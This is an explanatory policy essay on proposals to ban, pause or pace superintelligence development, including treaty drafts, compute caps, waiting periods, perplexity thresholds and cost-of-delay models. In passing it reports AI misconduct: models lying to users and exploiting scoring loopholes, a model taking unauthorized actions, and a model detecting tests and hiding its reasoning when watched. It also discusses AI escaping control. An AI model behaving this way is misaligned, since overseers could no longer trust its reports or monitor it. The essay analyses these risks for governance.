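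As evidence, Scher and colleagues point out that current models lie to users and exploit unintended ways of scoring well, despite their developers' efforts. This shows that developers can't reliably control their models now. The main disagreement is still whether they can learn enough from the failures of weaker systems before building stronger ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that superintelligence would cause extinction, but Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance would justify a ban, since governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A ban must still remove much of that risk without creating a comparable one, such as a war over data centres. Scher and colleagues also expect support from people who doubt that AI will escape control but fear mass unemployment or AI-assisted terrorism.

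Some proponents of a ban would rather halt AI development too early than too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must also control everyone who can run it. Waiting would also let chips spread further and give states more time to build secret data centres.

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 made the demand for a prohibition much more public. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is strong public support. Signatories didn't have to agree on how to measure scientific consensus or whether to bomb data centres to enforce the prohibition, so their support doesn't imply equal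 support for the MIRI draft.

### Objections

Hidden sites are already a serious problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A secret project with just 1,000 of them could exceed the 10^24 limit in about a month, though a run a thousand times larger would take it 79 years. A small hidden site is therefore not very dangerous at first, but after six years of threefold annual progress in algorithms, it could match the larger run in about forty days.

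McGinnis's objection still holds for research, which is harder to detect than chips. A few people with ordinary computers might find an approach to AI that needs far less compute, and Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would not be robust if they did.

Making AI research secret by law would also raise a free speech question in the United States. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when private citizens produce it. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have led the Supreme Court to rule on whether this violates freedom of speech, but the government dropped the case. A similar rule for AI would disrupt much more ordinary activity, because AI researchers already publish their work and share it across companies.

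Kurzweil's question about people with cancer also applies to AI. The draft allows specialised medical systems, but people would miss any discoveries that more general systems might have made. This loss could grow the longer the ban lasted.

Others worry that governments would abuse their new powers. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian leaders could misuse centralised chips and lists of researchers, but reply that without a ban, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This is a good argument against an unrestricted race, but a weaker one against milder regulation, which might avoid both dangers. Most countries would also have little say in the agreement, because amendments would bind every party once the Council's members agreed.

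Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement, but expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. If both governments believed that building a superintelligence would be suicidal, they would be in a stag hunt and could keep the agreement fairly easily. If either thought it could control one, it would have a strong reason to cheat and a veto to protect itself.

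### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Because a full agreement is not feasible for now, Scher and colleagues suggest working up to it in stages. The United States and China would start by making joint declarations and tracking chips. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps.

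The United States and China have taken a few of the early steps. In September, after Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November.

The American name for the talks, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The Chinese statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, not negotiations over a ban.

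In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two countries planned to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement resembles the declarations in the first stage, but it concerns how armies use AI rather than the capabilities developers give it.

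On the same day, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for international cooperation and open-source AI.

The two countries are also still in dispute over chip sales. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The MIRI draft would normally allow such sales between its parties if inspectors track every chip. The United States would therefore have to give up one of its main tools for staying ahead.

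In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary. It doesn't bind other countries or ban superintelligence.

Britain has made the most ambitious diplomatic proposal. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" when Britain hosts its summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards, none of which would prohibit building a superintelligence: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and benefits for the public.

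Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also said it was highly uncertain about its forecast.

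The compact would need support from both Washington and Beijing. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes that the United States didn't attend the group's 2025 summit and declined to join its declaration, which covered AI. Politico's reporting, summarised in Greek in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, suggests that few people know what form the compact will take. When Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami this month, he will probably begin private talks rather than make any major move.

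The Manchester summit will take place two years after MIRI published its draft. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, by then a training run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a model that would have taken nine times as much compute in 2025.

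## Slowing down instead of stopping

Neither Washington nor Beijing is negotiating a ban on superintelligence. AI companies have begun to talk about "pacing", which means slowing development without halting it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) called the term "pacing" "anodyne" and pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

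Slowing down would affect only future models. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes slowing automated AI research only at companies that cross set thresholds. Policymakers would first decide which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into new uses of AI or into making automated research safer.

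### From an open letter to a draft law

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. They asked the US government to help countries jointly develop the technical means and rules to slow automated AI research at every frontier company. They wanted the option to slow down, but thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to use it yet. People who disagreed about how soon the danger would come could therefore sign the same letter.

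Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress identify three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they conclude that the United States should take preparatory steps now, because it might need the option and would lose little by preparing if it didn't.

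Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave alignment research "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict China's supply of chips. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported him, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

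Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a federal law with five principles:

- *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
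- *Embedded evaluators.* Independent experts would get roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check whether a company's safety practices work as it describes them.
- *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* A new frontier model could not help to build more capable successors for its first 60 to 90 days.
- *Pacing the frontier.* Companies would have to meet safety standards before advancing their models past certain points.

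Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants such a law to set a minimum standard, so that states could pass stricter ones. The first three principles mostly give outsiders information. Only the last two, and the power to block a model, would directly slow anyone down.

### Capping the compute spent on research

An AI company divides its chips between serving customers and developing new models. Under a research cap, a regulator limits the share used for development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and development in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

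Such a cap slows both experiments and training runs but lets companies keep earning money from the models they already have. Auditors could check compliance using records of what each chip was doing, and later using monitoring devices attached to the hardware.

A cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to research delays that research only once, because the company's total compute keeps growing. Suppose a company gives half its compute to research and has to cut this to 20%. Its research compute falls to two-fifths of the previous level. But if its total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's stock of AI chips, research compute returns to its original level after about nine months and then grows as fast as before. To keep slowing the company, the regulator would have to lower the share repeatedly or limit the absolute amount.

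Companies could also evade a cap by relabelling their work. A model that answers a customer's questions and a model that writes training data for its successor do much the same computing, so auditors would have to know what the output was for. A company could also sell access to a customer who does AI research. Better algorithms, meanwhile, get more out of the compute that a cap still allows. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity, who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

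### Making new models wait

Waiting periods act directly on the feedback loop in which AI models help develop their successors. For a set time after a company finishes training a model, its staff can study the model and use it for safety work, but they have to rely on older models to help them develop the next one.

How much a waiting period slows research depends on how much better the new model is at research than the one before it. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as without it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Suppose that the newest model makes research twice as fast and the one before it makes research 1.7 times as fast. In a 90-day wait, researchers using the older model do what would take about 76 days with the newest one, so they lose about two weeks. If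 the newest model instead makes research ten times as fast and the older one only five times, they lose 45 days. A waiting period therefore slows research only a little while AI is a modest help, but much more once AI does most of the research.

A mandatory wait also sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, which has to shrink towards zero for growth to become infinite in a finite time. If the wait is 60 days, developers can get through at most six generations a year, however fast their AI works. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the tenth doubling of AI software takes about twelve days. If every doubling needs a newly trained model to do the research, a 60-day wait would make the tenth take at least five times as long. The wait wouldn't stop developers from making each generation a bigger improvement on the last.

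In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait. In the model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of wide distributions. They also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland admits is generous.

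Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In Lifland's model, keeping this rule throughout the acceleration delays full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of white-collar work by about four. He welcomes both waits but would like a longer one.

So even if the true figures are double the estimates, a 90-day wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. His proposal would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, and the agency might need to do so.

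Without good inspectors, companies could get around such a rule fairly easily. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release many small updates and call none of them significant. Anthropic's rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, but such work can overlap with capability work. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for building its successor.

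### Thresholds and the problem of measuring intelligence

With a threshold, developers agree on a level of capability and the safeguards it requires, and nobody goes beyond that level until the safeguards are ready. Progress below the threshold can go at full speed.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent a superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants these limits even if alignment succeeds, because people may be unable to control a perfectly aligned machine that they can't understand.

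To set a limit, developers need a common measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first *pretrain* a model by training it to predict a very large collection of text, and perplexity measures how well it has learned to do this.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers measure perplexity on text that wasn't used to train the model, using the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is the log-perplexity, and *e* raised to that average is the perplexity. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing at random between two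 tokens each time.

The table shows the levels that Pachocki mentions. The middle columns follow from the formula, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What appeared at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
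| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last row, but he doesn't know which. He also thinks that AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. So he wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They wouldn't cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

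Unlike a limit on compute, the measure picks up better algorithms as well as larger training runs. But Pachocki himself lists several problems. Developers use different test data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, an objection Microsoft's AI chief also made in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't see. Text is also partly random, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large gain in ability.

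The most serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they were released nearly three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could have made almost all of its progress in those years without breaking the agreement. Such an agreement would therefore have to rely heavily on Pachocki's "other measurements".

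It is also unclear how a developer would prove that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor a model. Rodriguez describes how hard monitoring already was with GPT-6 Astra. The model recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

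A company that sets its own threshold can also move it. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop at such a threshold. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Rodriguez reports. A shared or legal threshold would reduce the pressure to make such changes.

Lifland thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, since companies can't be trusted to weigh their own risks fairly. But he expects disputes over which models are dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is still primitive, and he prefers caps on research compute as the main tool for now. He has a good case, because auditors can count operations without agreeing on what a model might do, while decisions to block a model are only as reliable as the tests used to assess its risks.

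### Who can check a slowdown

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. In the meantime, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The two claims are compatible. Anthropic may lose customers and part of its lead by releasing a model late, but its researchers kept working, so they can start the January run with better methods than they had in November.

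In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Nobody else saw the original date or will see training begin, and the company alone decides when it is satisfied. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because it mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. He has less confidence in the 14-day rule, since Anthropic itself draws the line between capability work and exempt safety work.

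A pause that rivals can't verify does little to reassure them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a slowdown only if they notice soon enough when another firm breaks it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Embedded evaluators could supply some of this. With an employee's access, they could see which model the researchers were using and when a training run began. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But in his review of the November essay, thezvi says that companies haven't given evaluators full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could satisfy a legal duty to report risks with a document written only to comply. A law could define the evaluators' access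 and let them report violations to a regulator.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Some critics suspect that large companies want regulation because it would keep smaller ones out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says that if rules apply only to laboratories with large legal teams, those laboratories will end up writing them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also quotes his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on how to align the officials who would control the kill switch.

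Amodei answered that the rules could exempt less capable models and leave room for models that anyone can download, Fortune (2026) reported in August. The framework Anthropic proposed in June covers only developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

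These exemptions answer the worry about small companies fairly well, because a speed limit that binds only the leaders gives everyone else time to catch up. A company just below the threshold might still decide not to cross it, because it would then need evaluators, audits and lawyers. The exemptions also don't address Le Pogam's concern that the regulator could favour one company by approving its models faster than its rivals'.

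### Plan A: slowing down for a decade

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a much longer slowdown. In its "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo puts the chance that something like it will happen at 5–20%.

The two governments would start with the chips, as in the MIRI draft. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the steps:

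- The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make.
- They trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres. The group estimates that they could find 98.5%.
- They move the chips to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop.
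- Companies continue to train and sell models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate.
- In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling, when AI systems match the best human experts. They spend the following years using these systems to work on alignment.

Plan A would require developers to publish how they train their models, whereas the MIRI draft would restrict research. Kokotajlo argues that publication would improve safety research, expose unsafe practices and let other companies and countries catch up, so that no single one held all the power. Publication would also give any secret project the same methods.

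The group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. This is one reason Plan A doesn't hold AI at a low level indefinitely. Arms-control agreements also tend to collapse, and better algorithms would weaken Plan A's limits, as they would the limits in the MIRI draft.

A broken agreement could leave the world worse off than before because of a *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power that companies have built up but not used to advance AI. Kokotajlo accepts this objection. If factories keep making chips during a slowdown and the deal then collapses, developers could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and AI would improve much more suddenly. At the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, the stock of chips would grow tenfold in about two years and a hundredfold in about four.

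His solution is to make the build-up reversible. If the deal breaks down, the data centres built since it began would be destroyed. In principle this returns everyone to where they started. But the destruction would have to happen when trust has gone and the data centres are most valuable, and by then their owners would depend on them for ordinary business. The MIRI draft instead limits the problem by keeping AI chips under supervision and training runs small.

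Milder forms of pacing create overhangs too. A company that has kept research to 20% of its compute could switch the rest to research and have five times as much research compute within days. A waiting period is safer in this respect, because a company that breaks a 90-day rule gains at most 90 days' use of one model.

Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow Plan A, but thinks every alternative is worse. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* finds the economics appealing and the politics close to a fairy tale, since world leaders would have to set aside personal interest and greed. The plan gives China a reason to join, because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. To join, the United States would have to believe that the danger of winning the race outweighs the value of its lead.

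### Whether to pause first

Amodei and Lifland agree on much of what a law should contain but disagree about whether such a law is enough. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the Americans were serious. The two countries would then negotiate a long slowdown such as Plan A. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while the government tried to slow China down.

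Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small" and rarely mentions international agreements in his second essay. Lifland thinks making it that small would take many years of slower progress. Kokotajlo finds it absurd to expect a solution in three months, because developers couldn't rely on trial and error to find faults that a capable AI might hide until it was too late to correct them.

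Either delay could significantly reduce the American lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If Lifland's estimate for the 60 to 90 day wait is right and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the wait would use up two of those months. Unless China slowed down as well, Amodei's extra year or two would use up the whole lead and more.

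President Trump rejected the September proposal on these grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing called the proposed slowdown fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Its reaction is understandable, since Amodei wants to negotiate with China while restricting its access to chips.

Amodei thinks the chip restrictions make a slowdown feasible, since they hold China back while American companies take more care. Kokotajlo adds that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He therefore suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. His argument is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but it would weaken as they caught up.

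The first of Amodei's reasons applies only to a pause that China doesn't join. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he and Lifland disagree mainly about diplomacy, and an American pause is worth trying only if it makes a deal more likely. If he wouldn't, his case depends on the benefits of AI and his confidence that developers can make it safe. thezvi can't find an explanation of that confidence in the essay.

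Some politicians consider even Lifland's position too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. The bill would apply only in the United States, so it would face the same problem with China as a pause, but for much longer.

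## What delay costs and how long it is worth

Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities, the AI Futures Project proposes a ten-year delay, and Casar and Sanders would outlaw superintelligence permanently. If a safe superintelligence would cure diseases, then under each of these proposals some people would die whom it could have saved. Whether the proposals are worth it depends on how much safer the extra time makes superintelligence, and on whose lives we count.

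### Counting everyone who could ever live

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom included people who don't exist yet when he weighed the harm of delay. The energy of the stars could support an immense number of happy lives, and it goes to waste until people learn to use it, so delay loses some of those lives. Bostrom still concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should care far more about safety than about speed, because a delay wastes a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) destroys nearly all of it.

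Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for one billion years, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time. Bostrom therefore wrote that such a cut would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

This comparison assumes that nothing else destroys humanity during the wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence against dangers that continue every year until the launch. It is best to launch once another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by no more than the other dangers add. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years.

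Philosophers call this way of counting *impersonal*. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is good or bad only because of how it affects particular people, so someone who never exists loses nothing. The simplest version counts only people now alive.

### The break-even for people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion. If a safe superintelligence would immediately end all these deaths, then about 0.75% of the people now alive would die during a year's delay. The delay would save lives overall only if it cut the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

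The exact figure is lower when the risk is high, because many of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

| Risk if developers launch now | Cut needed from a year's delay | Cut as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

Safety researchers would need to make only modest progress to justify the delay if the risk is 20%, but they would need to remove most of the remaining danger within the year if it is 1%.

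The same arithmetic applies to Plan A. Between 7% and 8% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe under the plan at 15%. On that estimate, the delay would be worthwhile if the risk without it were above roughly 21%.

The break-even also depends on how many years, *G*, superintelligence would add to each life. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so the average person would lose 40 + *G* years in a catastrophe, while someone who dies during the delay loses *G*. At a low starting risk, the break-even is 0.75 × *G*/(40 + *G*) points, which is 0.73 for a gain of 1,360 years, 0.38 for 40 years and 0.15 for 10.

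How much doubt about the cures matters depends on whether we count lives or years of life. If there is only a 50% chance that a safe superintelligence would end death, a year's delay loses half as many lives on average, and the break-even halves. But if we count years and the possible gain is 1,360 years, the break-even falls only to 0.71 points, because doubt also reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe, most of which is extra life that people might never have had.

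Another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk enough to outweigh the losses from waiting. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the fourth year removes 1.25 percentage points but the fifth only about 0.6, so developers should launch after four years. If the risk instead fell by only 1% of what remained each year after the first halving, the second year would remove just 0.1 points, and developers should launch after one year.

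### Bostrom's model of the best launch date

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of existing people in much more detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. Some other writers compare it to Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk that everyone dies. That holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would extend the average remaining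 life only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

Developers don't have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next calculates the best delay. Let *p*₀ be the starting risk, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, developers should launch at once. The longest waits come when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because very slow progress gives little reason to wait and very fast progress finishes the work quickly.

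Bostrom sets the death rate *m*₀ at 2.5% a year (1/40), but people now alive are dying at 0.75% a year because many are young. His figure therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of more than three. The table compares the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives at the current death rate.

| Yearly fall in risk | Death rate while waiting | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
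|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years |
| 10% | 0.75% | No wait | 11 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 2.5% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 0.75% | 2.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 90% | 2.5% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 0.75% | 1.2 years | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |

The longest waits at 0.75% are somewhat too long, because the death rate will rise as the people now alive get older. Even so, the change turns some of Bostrom's short pauses into something like Plan A.

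His results also depend on how people value a long life. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, developers in the basic model should launch at once. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait is 29 years, because the centuries they might gain count for little. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, developers should again launch at once. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life makes the best wait 4.4 years.

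### When to pause

Safety research may speed up once developers have the actual system to study. In Bostrom's model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half. If the system is ready now, the best pause is usually 1.3 years for an initial risk of 20% or 50%, and about six years for a risk of 80%.

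He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. In many of his scenarios, even speeding up development would be worthwhile, to reach this productive period sooner. The advice is hard to follow in a close race, because a developer that is only a few months ahead would lose its lead by pausing alone for 1.3 years.

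Tests can make a pause more useful. In another version of the model, a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test, and developers decide whether to launch after seeing the results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. In both cases, developers have to be willing to act on the results.

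A badly designed pause can do harm beyond the delay itself. Bostrom worries that AI work would move to the military or to less careful countries, or that a temporary ban would become permanent. If superintelligence would end death, a 5% chance of a permanent ban is about as bad for people now alive as seven years of certain delay.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year gains far more from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old does. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the opposing view that a life is complete at about seventy, which would favour a much longer delay. He argues that people may feel seventy years is enough only because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

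### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom says he is exploring one part of ethics and doesn't endorse a particular policy, but the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances and says the race threatens his chances of reaching 65.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that many existing people want their children to flourish and humanity to continue, as well as longer lives for themselves. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. That answers the point about children fairly well, but not the one about humanity. If people think the end of humanity would add a loss as great as the deaths of everyone alive, the break-even halves to about 0.38 points, even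 if we count only the wishes of the living.

Another reader pointed out that a superintelligence could do worse than kill everyone, since powerful people might align it with themselves and rule the rest forever. Someone replied that such rulers would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines did all the work better. Others answered that some rulers enjoy domination or cruelty. The possibility of any outcome that people consider worse than death makes safety more valuable and lowers the break-even.

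Critics also asked why Bostrom gives no probability that medicine could defeat ageing without superintelligence. He does calculate how long the best pause would be if death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 when AGI became available. For a system that is ready now and has an 80% risk, the pause rises from about six years to 18, or to 34 if people discount the future less. He agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait, but says progress on ageing has been slow.

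### Growth against survival

Delay would also postpone the economic growth that AI could bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk that growth can justify. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can decide when to switch it off.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ = 1, to a quarter if γ = 2, and to an eighth if γ = 3.

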